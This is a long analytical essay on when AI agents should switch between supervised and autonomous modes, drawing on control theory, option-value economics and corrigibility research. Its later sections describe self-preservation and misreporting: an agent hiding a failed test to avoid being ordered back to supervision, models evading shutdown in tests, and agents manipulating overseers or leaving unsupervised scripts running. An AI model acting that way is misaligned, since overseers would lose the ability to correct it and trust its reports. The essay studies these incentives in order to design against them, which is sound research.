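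If the gap between the two thresholds is more than twice the largest error, noise alone can't cause this back-and-forth. Suppose the system creates the sub-agent when the estimated saving reaches 3 and removes it when the estimate falls to −3. With errors of up to 1, the true saving must change by at least 4 between one switch and the opposite one. If it changes by at most 0.5 per step, the switches are at least eight steps apart.

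A wide gap between thresholds can also leave the system in the wrong architecture. If the true saving falls to −1.5 and stays there, the estimate never reaches −3, so the system keeps the sub-agent and loses 1.5 units at every step, or 150 over a hundred steps. A minimum stay, by contrast, delays every early switch, even an urgent one, but only for a limited time. A designer could combine the two by starting with a wide gap and narrowing it the longer the agent stays in a mode.

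### A filter that locks the mode

Nakamura and colleagues add a timing rule that determines when the agent's choice can trigger a switch. Their learner selects one of several controllers at each step to keep the total cost low, without knowing the disturbances or costs in advance. After each step, it calculates the total cost each controller would have incurred so far and gives higher probabilities to those with lower totals.

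The learner keeps its current controller as often as the probabilities allow, because drawing one afresh at every step would make it switch constantly. If the current controller's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45, for example, the learner keeps it with probability 0.9. This method makes as few switches as those probabilities allow, but two switches can still fall close together.

The dwell-time filter prevents that by treating the learner's choice as tentative. If the last switch was fewer than a set number of steps ago, the filter keeps the current controller running. Otherwise, it applies the learner's choice. The learner keeps updating its probabilities while switching is locked, so when the lock ends, its choice can reflect everything it has observed.

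The length of the lock depends on how far a controller can overshoot and how quickly it recovers. In the example at the start of this section, Nakamura and colleagues use bounds under which a disturbance can grow by a factor of up to 5.2 and then shrinks by at least 22% per step. It could still be 1.17 times its original size after six steps but is at most 0.91 times after seven, so they lock each controller for seven steps.

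Seven steps is the shortest lock that guarantees the system won't grow without limit, but the guarantee is loose. Each disturbance in the example is at most 0.2, yet their formula limits the distance from zero only to about 289. A ten-step lock would lower that limit to about 48. A designer who wants the system to stay near its target should therefore choose a lock somewhat longer than the minimum.

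After each tentative switch, the lock can make the agent use a controller other than the learner's choice for at most the length of the lock. If the largest difference in cost between two controllers is 1 unit per step, 20 tentative switches add at most 140 units of cost with a seven-step lock and 200 with a ten-step lock. The lock increases the learner's regret against the best single controller, but Nakamura and colleagues proved that this regret still grows only as the square root of the number of steps. If the learner is tuned for the lock, doubling the lock's length raises their upper bound on regret by at most 41%.

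The filter helped in one of two experiments. When the costs changed at random, the learner did about as well without the filter as with it. In the other experiment, Nakamura and colleagues built a sequence of costs that pushed the learner to alternate between the two controllers in the table. Without the filter, both the regret and the distance from zero became much larger. The filter was therefore worth having to guard against this pattern, since it did little harm when the pattern didn't occur.

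These results require the learner to know what every controller would have cost. If it sees only the cost of the controller it used, regret grows faster when each switch adds to the cost, as in the previous section. An AI agent usually sees only the cost of the mode it used, because it can't replay a day's work in another mode.

### Leaving at once and returning late

The filter locks every mode for the same length of time, including a dangerous one. An agent that had just started acting alone would have to continue for the rest of its minimum stay, even if it had begun to delete the wrong files. A designer can avoid this by slowing only the return to the riskier mode.

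In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, Sprague and Ögren (2023) prove that a robot can use such a rule and still reach its goal. A behaviour tree repeatedly checks a series of conditions to decide which controller should run. They start with a tree whose controller is guaranteed to finish the task, and add a data-driven controller, such as a neural network, that may be faster but has no such guarantee. The new controller runs only while the risk is acceptable and time remains. If the risk becomes too high, another controller takes over to reduce it. When the time is up, the original controller finishes the task.

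With a single limit on risk, the robot might switch rapidly back and forth between the neural network and the risk-reducing controller. Sprague and Ögren therefore replace the condition "risk acceptable" with "risk acceptable now, and for the last T seconds". The robot leaves the neural network as soon as the risk is too high, and can return only after the risk has stayed acceptable for T seconds. In their implementation, a counter rises while the risk is acceptable and drops to zero when it isn't. If T is ten seconds and the risk briefly rises too high after nine, the wait starts again.

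The guarantee still holds because the new condition only moves some situations from the neural network to the risk-reducing controller. It adds no new way out of this part of the tree, and the time limit still ends the cycle. However, the wait uses up part of that limit, because the clock in the formal version runs from the start of the task. With a limit of 60 seconds and a T of 10 seconds, three interruptions leave the neural network at most 30 seconds.

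*Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees* measured what this kind of protection can cost.

That 2018 paper simulated a pendulum that had to swing upright. The neural network alone took 10.3 seconds. The full behaviour tree, which added a safety controller and a slower controller with a guarantee, took 14.8 seconds and used 20% more impulse, a measure of total force over time. The comparison covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much time or impulse a delayed return alone would add.

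An agent can leave the riskier mode immediately and still satisfy Eslami and Yu's theorem, because the theorem sets a minimum for the average stay, not for each stay. If the agent must spend at least T seconds in the cautious mode each time, it can enter and leave the riskier mode at most about once every T seconds. It then switches at most twice per T seconds, so its average stay is at least T/2. T would have to exceed 2.77 seconds to meet the 1.39-second requirement. This works only if both modes are stable, and Sprague and Ögren don't assume that the neural network is.

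For an AI agent, the riskier mode might be acting alone and the cautious one asking first. In the coding session described earlier, auto mode resumed as soon as the developer approved the blocked command. With a delayed return, the agent would have kept asking for a while after that approval. A designer could measure the delay by counting actions that a person or reviewer model has checked. Seconds may be a poor unit, since an agent that sits idle for ten minutes gives no evidence that it's safe. The designer can also combine the delay with a rule that someone must approve the return. Leaving the riskier mode quickly and returning to it slowly doesn't help if the check misses the risk.

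### Missing numbers for language-model agents

To use the theorem, a designer needs to know how fast each mode corrects errors, how much a switch can set the system back, and how sensitive the system is to adaptation and delay. Eslami and Yu say that limits on these quantities may be hard to verify for complex decision processes such as those involving large language models, and they leave methods for estimating them to future work. The budget in their model also has no term for misunderstandings, although an agent that misreads an instruction may switch modes or revise its goal for the wrong reason.

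*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two-threshold rules. It discusses a formula that calculates the average stay in a mode under such a rule from the improvement required before a switch, the rate at which the system discounts old evidence, and the number of modes. The formula assumes a linear process with limited noise, conditions "which nothing establishes for an agent".

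In some systems, the software can learn the minimum stay from data. Chekan and Langbort (2023), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching with Minimum Cost*, study a system in which an outsider dictates the next mode and the controller decides when to switch. The controller doesn't know how the modes behave, so it estimates their behavior as it runs and calculates a minimum stay for each switch. Earlier methods used cautious limits that made the system perform worse. Chekan and Langbort prove that their method's regret, meaning how much worse it performs than if it knew the modes in advance, grows in proportion to the number of modes and the square root of the number of switches, so four times as many switches would only double the regret.

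Their proof covers linear systems, in which a few matrices describe everything a mode does. Nobody has such a description of a coding agent, and the distance between its work and a finished program isn't a number that shrinks at a known rate. A designer can still run the agent on the same tasks with different minimum stays to see which ones work, but unlike the theorem, these tests wouldn't guarantee anything about new tasks. The designer would have to repeat the tests after changing the model or adding a slow tool, since either could change how long the agent needs to recover from a switch.

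## Switches that cannot be undone

A minimum stay eventually ends, but some switches cannot be undone. Adding an "irreversibility cost" to these switches may mean penalizing the agent for the options a switch closes, which discourages irreversible switches, or deliberately making a switch hard to reverse, which creates more of them. The argument for the penalty comes from economics, where the value of keeping a choice open has a precise definition.

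### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the choice between preserving land and permanently developing it when the consequences of development are uncertain. If people will learn more about the consequences later, preserving the land has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because they can still choose once they know. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that people in an experiment took less irreversible positions when they expected more information, as Henry's theory recommends.

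The same reasoning applies to an agent's operating modes. Suppose an agent will work for two periods. In supervised mode, where a person approves its actions, it yields 10 units per period. In autonomous mode, it yields 14 if it is reliable and 2 if it isn't. There is a 75% chance that it is reliable, so autonomous mode yields 11 on average. After the first period, the developer finds out whether the agent is reliable, whichever mode it was in.

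| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now, with a way back | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Switch now, with no way back | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 13 | 23 |

The 13 comes from using autonomous mode if the agent proves reliable and supervised mode if it doesn't, which gives 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10. If the switch cannot be undone, there is a 25% chance of getting 2 in the second period instead of 10, an average loss of 2. The right penalty for irreversibility is therefore 2 units. An agent that treats the switch as reversible values switching at 24 and waiting at 23, so it switches. Subtracting the penalty lowers the value of switching to 22, so the agent waits.

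A reversible switch is worth making now if the chance of reliability is above 67%, and an irreversible one only if that chance is above 80%.

The charge also has to grow with the length of the job, because a flat charge set for a short job would be far too low for a long one. The average loss is 2 units for every later period, so an agent with ten periods left after the first would lose 20 units on average, while waiting one period would still lose only 1.

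These results hold for all-or-nothing choices, such as most changes of mode. When the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many folders an agent may edit, expecting to learn more later can sometimes justify a larger commitment now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice.

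### Charging for the loss only once

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the charge as a shadow tax that corrects for ignoring the chance to learn. Someone who makes this mistake expects only 11 in the second period after waiting, for a total of 21, and so prefers the irreversible switch, which is worth 22. The tax is the true value of waiting minus this mistaken estimate, 23 − 21 = 2. It lowers the value of switching to 20, so this person now prefers to wait.

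In this example, the tax equals the loss from being unable to switch back, but the two can differ. If the chance of reliability were 60%, the loss would be 3.2 and the tax 2.4. A charge equal to the loss corrects an agent that wrongly assumes it can switch back, while a charge equal to the tax corrects one that knows it can't but ignores what it could learn by waiting. A designer has to know which mistake the agent makes before setting the charge.

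An agent that makes neither mistake needs no charge. Suppose autonomous mode yields an extra 2 units in the first period, perhaps because of a deadline. The irreversible switch is then worth 24 and waiting 23, so the agent should switch. Charging it another 2 would count the same loss twice, lowering the value of switching to 22 and wrongly making the agent wait. Fisher and Hanemann say that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit to add to a calculation that already allows for future information.

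*Metis AI* (2026) argues that most AI systems commit too early because they maximize expected value and treat each decision as a one-off calculation. The one-off calculation causes the mistake, because an agent that plans through both periods also maximizes expected value, and it waits.

Investment theory has a related measure, the value of being able to postpone. In the example, this value is only 1 unit, because being able to postpone raises the best available total from 22 to 23. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this measure and quasi-option value are formally equivalent. But the proof assumes that someone who ignored future learning would also choose to wait, and in the example that person would switch. A charge of 1 would leave the agent indifferent between switching and waiting.

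Option value matters even when an agent can reverse a switch, if reversing it takes resources. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that can enter and leave a market where the price moves at random. Suppose the firm makes one unit a year at a running cost of 10, entering and leaving cost 20 each, and interest is 5%. Interest on 20 is 1 a year, so a firm that expected the price to stay the same would enter above 11 and leave below 9. Dixit showed that when the price is random, the firm should wait for a price higher than 11 before entering and lower than 9 before leaving. The gap between the two thresholds was significant even when entry and exit cost little. This is a two-threshold rule like those in the previous section, but here the gap protects option value instead of filtering out noise. If the better mode keeps changing unpredictably, an agent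 should switch only when the other mode's advantage is larger than what would just make up for the resources the switch uses.

### When only the switch can teach

As the OECD notes in its account of quasi-option value, uncertainty and irreversibility make waiting worthwhile only if there is also an opportunity to learn. If the developer can find out whether the agent is reliable only by switching it to autonomous mode, waiting yields 10 in the first period and an average of 11 in the second, for a total of 21. The irreversible switch yields 22, so it is better. Waiting becomes worthwhile if it has more than a 50% chance of revealing whether the agent is reliable.

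Fisher and Hanemann use the term "dependent learning" for cases where only taking the action reveals the information. For example, only drilling shows whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest stands. Learning about an agent's reliability is partly like both examples. In supervised mode, a person sees which proposals deserve refusal, so waiting to switch reveals ordinary mistakes. Waiting reveals less about how the agent copes when nobody answers its questions, or whether it behaves the same way when nobody checks.

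Even then, the developer may not need a full switch. Suppose running a tenth of the tasks autonomously is enough to show whether the agent is reliable, and those tasks must stay autonomous afterwards. The first period yields 10.1 and the second 12.8, totalling 22.9, almost as much as if the developer could learn this without committing any tasks. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right policy depends on how much development it takes to get the information.

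Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, worked out when to stop watching. Their decision-maker chooses between a known reward and an uncertain one, which it estimates from noisy observations. After j observations, one more can raise the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

where σ is the typical error of a single observation. The gain is largest when the two rewards look equal, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. If σ is 10 units, waiting for each observation costs 1 unit and the switch itself costs nothing, a fifth observation can add at most 0.89 and isn't worth the wait. If waiting costs a tenth as much, the limit is forty observations. This reward arrives only once. An agent that will use its new mode for a hundred periods has more at stake, so its developer should watch for longer.

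*Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that waiting can also close options, because an opportunity may pass. In the two-period example, the agent should make the irreversible switch now if there is more than a one-in-three chance that autonomous mode will become unavailable after the first period.

### Why a reversible switch may not be reversible

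Because leaving autonomous mode is easy, the switch looks like the reversible one worth 24, but leaving doesn't undo what the agent has done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Deleting part of the conversation restores its earlier knowledge. Whether anyone can restore the world depends on the action:

| Class of action | Example | What it takes to go back |
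|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | Nothing |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Deleting it |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | Nothing works |

They rate a task by the share of its tools in the first two rows. This measure is rough because it counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. A task with nine harmless tools and one payment tool scores 0.9 even if the agent makes a payment every minute.

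Zhai and colleagues also tested how much work an agent must discard when the user's wishes change midway. Their method rolls back only to the earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the new wishes. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it matched the quality of starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. No rollback method can undo an irreversible action, so designers can only delay such actions or provide tools that reverse them.

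Reversibility is also a matter of degree, and *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a graded score for it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) recommends that the agent should consult a person before acting if no acceptable budget guarantees that it can undo the action. In the two-period example, each extra percentage point of risk that switching back will fail lowers the value of switching by 0.02, and waiting is better when that risk is above 50%.

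That risk may be high now. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other data between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a bad record and its consequences. Even fewer could reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment.

A charge on the switch has to cover everything the agent might do afterwards. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) instead propose charging for each action as it happens. Each charge equals the loss likely to remain after refunds and repairs, and further actions are blocked once the total reaches a fixed limit. Software outside the agent sets the charges, so the agent can't lower one by declaring a non-refundable payment refundable.

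Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a trading day. When a price alert prompted them all to buy, every order passed its own check, but their combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the limit. A shared budget counted 52% of each order's value against the limit, because the actual loss exceeds that share only one time in twenty. This kept the total within the limit in all 300 runs, but the budget admitted only 14% of the orders in the rush and then blocked routine purchases until it renewed.

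The simulation also shows that it is safer to set a charge too high than too low. At half the correct charge, the agents exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and nothing in the accounts revealed it. At four times the correct charge, they completed only 5% of the business they proposed, which a manager would notice and correct. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler knew the correct charge because they had specified the losses. When the price alert also made orders harder to recover, the original charges were too low and the agents exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Charges may also be too low during an agent's first weeks in a new mode, because one misunderstanding can spoil many actions at once.

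### Old instructions with new memories

A switch can also change an agent's memory in ways that remain after the switch is reversed. Tallam (2026) calls this a ratchet in *Layered Mutability*. An agent's instructions influence what it stores in memory, and its memory influences what it does later. Restoring the old instructions leaves the memory in place, and the longer people wait to restore them, the more the memory may have changed. Tallam concludes that people should review an agent as often as its deepest changeable part changes. For example, if memory changes daily, checking the instructions monthly is not often enough.

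Tallam tested this on an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its original instructions called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited ones for brief, decisive answers. While the edited instructions were in force, the agent met users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store those exchanges. Tallam then restored the original instructions and kept the memory. A larger model scored the answers to five tasks, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete data:

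| Instructions and memory | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, no memory | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the original instructions were restored. Anyone who read only the instructions would have thought the agent was back to normal.

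Tallam calls the result preliminary. It covers one model and five tasks, and another model assigned the scores. The experiment also had no control agent that met the same users but kept its original instructions throughout. Such an agent might also have become more decisive, because the stored exchanges showed that users wanted quick, confident answers. The experiment therefore shows that restoring the instructions wasn't enough to restore the original behaviour, but it doesn't show that editing them caused the remaining difference.

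A second pilot used 240 answers from two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It measured how far each answer was in meaning from the original agent's answer, without using a model as judge. After Tallam restored the instructions, the distance was still 78% of its earlier size for one model and 80% for the other. But the memory in this pilot held the same fifty general technical questions and answers whatever the instructions, so the restored agent received exactly what a never-edited agent with that memory would have received. The pilot shows that adding a memory changes the answers, but it doesn't show that the edited instructions left a trace. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the two explanations and plans a larger study that also clears the memory.

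In both experiments the model itself stayed the same, so clearing the memory would have restored the original agent, but it would also have erased everything useful the agent had stored. A developer who saves a copy of the memory before the switch can restore that copy and lose only what was added afterwards. Checking the result requires testing the agent's behaviour as well as reading its files. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for long-running agents, includes a task in which the agent must choose between four plans after a rollback, according to its current priorities.

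### Locking a mode on purpose

Deliberately locking an agent into a mode gives up the option to change it later in return for protection. A tired developer can't switch modes on impulse, and an attacker who gets into the system later can't switch them either. But if the mode was the wrong choice, the people in charge can't correct it.

What a lock costs depends on the mode. In the two-period example, locking the agent into supervised mode lowers the total from 23 to 20, because a reliable agent never gets to use its abilities. Locking it into autonomous mode lowers the total from 24 to 22. The permissive lock looks cheaper, but only because the example assumes that an unreliable agent does little harm. Suppose that it destroys valuable data and yields −100 per period instead of 2:

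| Yield of an unreliable agent acting alone | Cost of a supervised lock | Cost of an autonomous lock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −100 | 3 | 27.5 |

If an agent is permanently locked in supervised mode, people lose at most the gains that autonomy would have brought. When the agent is locked in autonomous mode instead, the losses grow with the damage it can do, and they fall on people who can see the damage but can't stop it.

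Even a supervised lock is justified only if the threat is fairly serious. Suppose the yield is −100 and, without a lock, somebody might switch an unreliable agent to autonomous mode in the second period. The lock is worth its 3 units only if the chance of that switch exceeds 11%. If the yield is 2, the lock is never worth it. An autonomous lock protects against the opposite interference, such as an attacker disabling an agent that shuts down overheating machinery. A permission covering only the emergency shutdown would give the same protection without locking in the rest of the agent's authority.

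Locks also affect decisions made before they take effect. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that people should start with a smaller investment if they might be unable to reduce it later, and a larger one if they might be unable to increase it. By the same logic, a company that can never expand an agent's authority has a reason to grant too much at the start, so permanently locking an agent into supervised mode could lead to less supervision.

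A temporary lock avoids most of these costs. If the agent must stay in supervised mode for the first period and the developer can then choose, the total is 23, the same as for waiting voluntarily. Claude Code has roughly this kind of lock, since users can turn on the mode that skips permission checks only when they start a session. This prevents them from switching out of impatience in the middle of a task, and a mistaken lock lasts only until the session ends.

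Locking the mode or the instructions also leaves other ways for the agent's behavior to change. In Tallam's first experiment, locking the restored agent's instructions would not have made its answers less decisive, because the memory was still there. Locking the memory too would stop that, but the agent could then no longer learn from its work.

Anthropic intends to revise Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, rather than lock it permanently. It warns that parts of the document may look "deeply wrong in retrospect". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi objects that the document doesn't specify who must approve a revision. He suggests that Anthropic always consult Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, and the latest Claude Opus model before a change, and say so publicly if it overrides either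 of them. This is less demanding than the process for amending the US constitution, which requires the consent of three quarters of the states.

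## How a switching charge affects willingness to be corrected

A switching charge doesn't prevent people from changing an agent's mode, as a lock does, but it may give the agent a reason to stop them. If the agent loses something at every switch, including those a person orders, it gains by making such orders less likely. This makes it less corrigible, meaning more likely to resist when the people in charge try to correct, restrict or shut it down.

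### What an order costs the agent

Suppose an agent earns 10 units an hour in autonomous mode and 8 in supervised mode, and has five hours of work left. If its developer orders it back to supervised mode now, it will earn 40 units instead of 50, a loss of 10. A charge of 3 units on every switch raises the loss to 13 units.

An agent that maximizes its total would give up almost 13 units to avoid the order. Suppose it can hide a failed test, which takes 4.5 units of effort and lowers the chance of an order from 50% to 10%. Without the charge, hiding the test is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, less than the effort it takes, so the agent reports the failure. The charge raises the value of hiding it to 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 units, so the agent hides it.

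The charge makes up more of the incentive near the end of a job. With half an hour left, the agent loses 1 unit from an order without the charge and 4 with it.

An agent has an incentive to resist correction even without a switching charge. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argued that an agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to operate, and so has reason to prevent its own shutdown. The same reasoning applies to losing autonomous mode, though that is milder than shutdown.

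The calculation assumes that the agent learns nothing from the order. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an emphatic request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm. Suppose the agent would lose 100 units, by its own goals, from a serious mistake that supervision would prevent. Without the charge, it gains by complying if the order convinces it that the chance of such a mistake is above 10%. The charge raises this threshold to 13%, so the agent needs stronger evidence before it will accept correction.

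This defence depends on the agent having roughly the right goal and trusting the person's judgement. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would study which drugs satisfy people most, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof that even an agent with the right goal may resist shutdown if it has information the person lacks.

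Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that clear instructions matter a great deal and that the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophic situations.

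These models are now more than a year old, and the experiment had no switching charge. A developer could test the effect of a charge more directly by adapting the method in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests at different points in existing tasks and recorded sessions. The developer would instead insert orders to return to supervised mode, then compare agents trained with and without a charge.

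### Charging only for switches the agent starts

The obvious fix is to charge the agent only for switches that it starts and that expand its autonomy. The agent then loses 10 units instead of 13 when it is ordered back to supervised mode. That loss is the difference in earnings between the two modes, so changing the charge cannot remove it.

The extra 3 can also reappear if the order is temporary, because the agent incurs the charge when it returns to autonomous mode. The developer can avoid this by initiating the return or waiving the charge for it.

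The repair also gives the agent a reason to get the developer to order the switch. When the agent is in supervised mode with five hours left, switching to autonomous mode gains it 10 units. It keeps only 7 if it starts the switch itself but all 10 if the developer does, so it would give up as many as 3 units to persuade the developer. For example, it might ask so many trivial questions that the developer gives up and turns on autonomous mode.

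*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) discusses a similar problem, in which agents that benefit from shutdown have a reason to manipulate people into shutting them down. It argues that the problem is not so serious, but that is less reassuring here because successful manipulation would leave the agent acting alone instead of switched off.

### Penalties for resisting

A designer could also penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking their orders. Soares and colleagues think this is generally unsatisfactory because it gives the agent a reason to search for methods that the designer's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

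It is also hard to make the penalty large enough. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to stop AI agents, cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that disobedience is never worthwhile only if the penalty is infinitely larger than any task reward.

A finite penalty can be enough to keep an agent open to correction if the task reward has a limit. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate goals with decreasing weights: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. If the task can earn or lose at most 50 units, the conditions in the proof allow the weight on deference to be just over 200 times the weight on the task.

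In the one-round version, however, the agent satisfies the deference goal only by waiting for a person's decision, so it always waits, which amounts to permanent supervised mode. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. The extended guarantee limits the probability of a violation if the agent has learned each goal accurately enough, which depends on its training data.

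### Compensating payments

A designer can compensate the agent for obeying instead of penalizing resistance. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator or control the person, unless it were indifferent to the explosion. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the general aim as a switch between two goals, where the agent has no reason to prevent or cause the switch. An order to change mode could work the same way.

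The payment consists of points in the agent's score. Soares and colleagues set it equal to

(expected total without the order) − (expected total with the order)

In the example with a charge of 3 on every switch, the payment is 50 − 37 = 13. The agent's total is then 50 whether or not the order comes.

The payment must change as the job progresses. With two hours left, the order reduces the agent's payoff by only 7 units, so a payment of 13 would leave the agent 6 units better off and give it a reason to misbehave until somebody ordered it back. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent can benefit from preventing a shutdown order if its payoff for shutdown is too low, and from provoking one if that payoff is too high. If the payment exactly offsets the loss, the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of an order. Any charge on ordered switches is then pointless, because the payment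 rises by the same amount.

The method has two known failures. One concerns the programs and other agents that an agent creates. Suppose the agent writes a script that would keep running without supervision after an order to return. Making the script obey the order takes 1 unit of effort. If the script doesn't obey, the damage subtracts 1,000 units from the agent's total, but the method adds 1,000 to offset it. The agent ends with 49 units if it makes the script obey and 50 if it doesn't, so it skips the work. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the effort and however large the damage.

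The other failure is that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". In one example, the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. It can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the formula gives the agent 10 after tails too. By the same logic, a coding agent could gain by arranging to be ordered back to supervised mode whenever its tests fail.

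Soares and colleagues suggest that the second failure may be fixable. The formula could use what the agent would have received in the same situation if nobody had pressed the button. After tails, the agent would have received nothing, so the arm gains nothing. Soares and colleagues consider the problem with scripts harder, because it follows from compensating the agent for every loss. A variant by Armstrong avoids this problem, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

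### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) changed how the agent learns from interruptions instead of compensating it for them. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside.

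Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it learns to do the task as well as it could if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Suppose a robot's next step is worth 10 units if it continues and nothing if a person stops it, which happens half the time. Q-learning, a standard method, values the step by the best available action, so its estimate approaches 10. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that followed, so its estimate approaches 5. A robot trained with Sarsa would therefore prefer a detour worth 6 where nobody interrupts it. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

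One condition is that interruptions must sometimes fail during training, because an agent that people always stop in the same place can't explore beyond it. The proof allows a schedule in which an interruption works with probability 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that situation. An interruption then has a 90% chance of working on the hundredth visit and a 99% chance on the ten-thousandth. That failure rate may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an agent that is deleting a live database.

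The result also requires the agent to treat interruptions as outside its task. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can choose a course worth 2 units without interruptions but less than 1.75 if people interrupt at least half the time, or a course worth 1.8 that has no interruptions. An agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the second. Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the method therefore needs a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. A coding agent that has read the documentation for its own modes knows about both.

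Orseau and Armstrong prove that even a highly capable agent need not resist interruption. Their idealized agent, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and in the long run. Developers usually train language-model agents with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the agent actually took.

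### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. For example, a person may have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown, and a small pay rise in either may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, which any small improvement to either option would turn into a preference.

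The gap is needed because a useful agent must prefer earning 50 units to earning 49 when shutdown comes at the same time. If it were indifferent between earning 49 and some outcome with an earlier shutdown, it would prefer earning 50 to that outcome, which would give it a reason to delay shutdown. An agent with gaps can lack a preference between that outcome and earning either 49 or 50.

Thornley's proposal concerns shutdown, but the same idea could apply to an order to return to supervised mode. Suppose there is no switching charge, and the agent can spend 1 unit on blocking the order, which lowers the order's probability from 90% to 10%.

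| Choice | Total if the order comes | Total if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the order alone | 40 | 50 | 41 |
| Block it | 39 | 49 | 48 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and blocks the order. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each time at which the order might come. Blocking is worse by 1 unit in both columns, so this agent does not block the order.

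Without the small cost of blocking, the two rows would be equal and the agent would have no reason not to block. Thornley therefore wants interference with shutdown always to cost the agent something, and a designer could add a small charge where it doesn't. A charge of 3 for obeying the order would lower both figures in the first column equally, so it wouldn't change the agent's choice.

Thornley's agent also ignores the chance that its behaviour will lead to shutdown. If stealing earns 2 units and working earns 1, it steals, even if people will almost certainly shut it down for stealing. Thornley replies that any imperfectly aligned agent will sometimes misbehave, and that an agent that behaves well to avoid shutdown would also disable the shutdown button. Because Thornley's agent doesn't resist shutdown, people can shut it down and retrain it not to steal. This reply is weaker when applied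 to switching modes, because the agent may do irreversible damage before anyone orders it to switch back.

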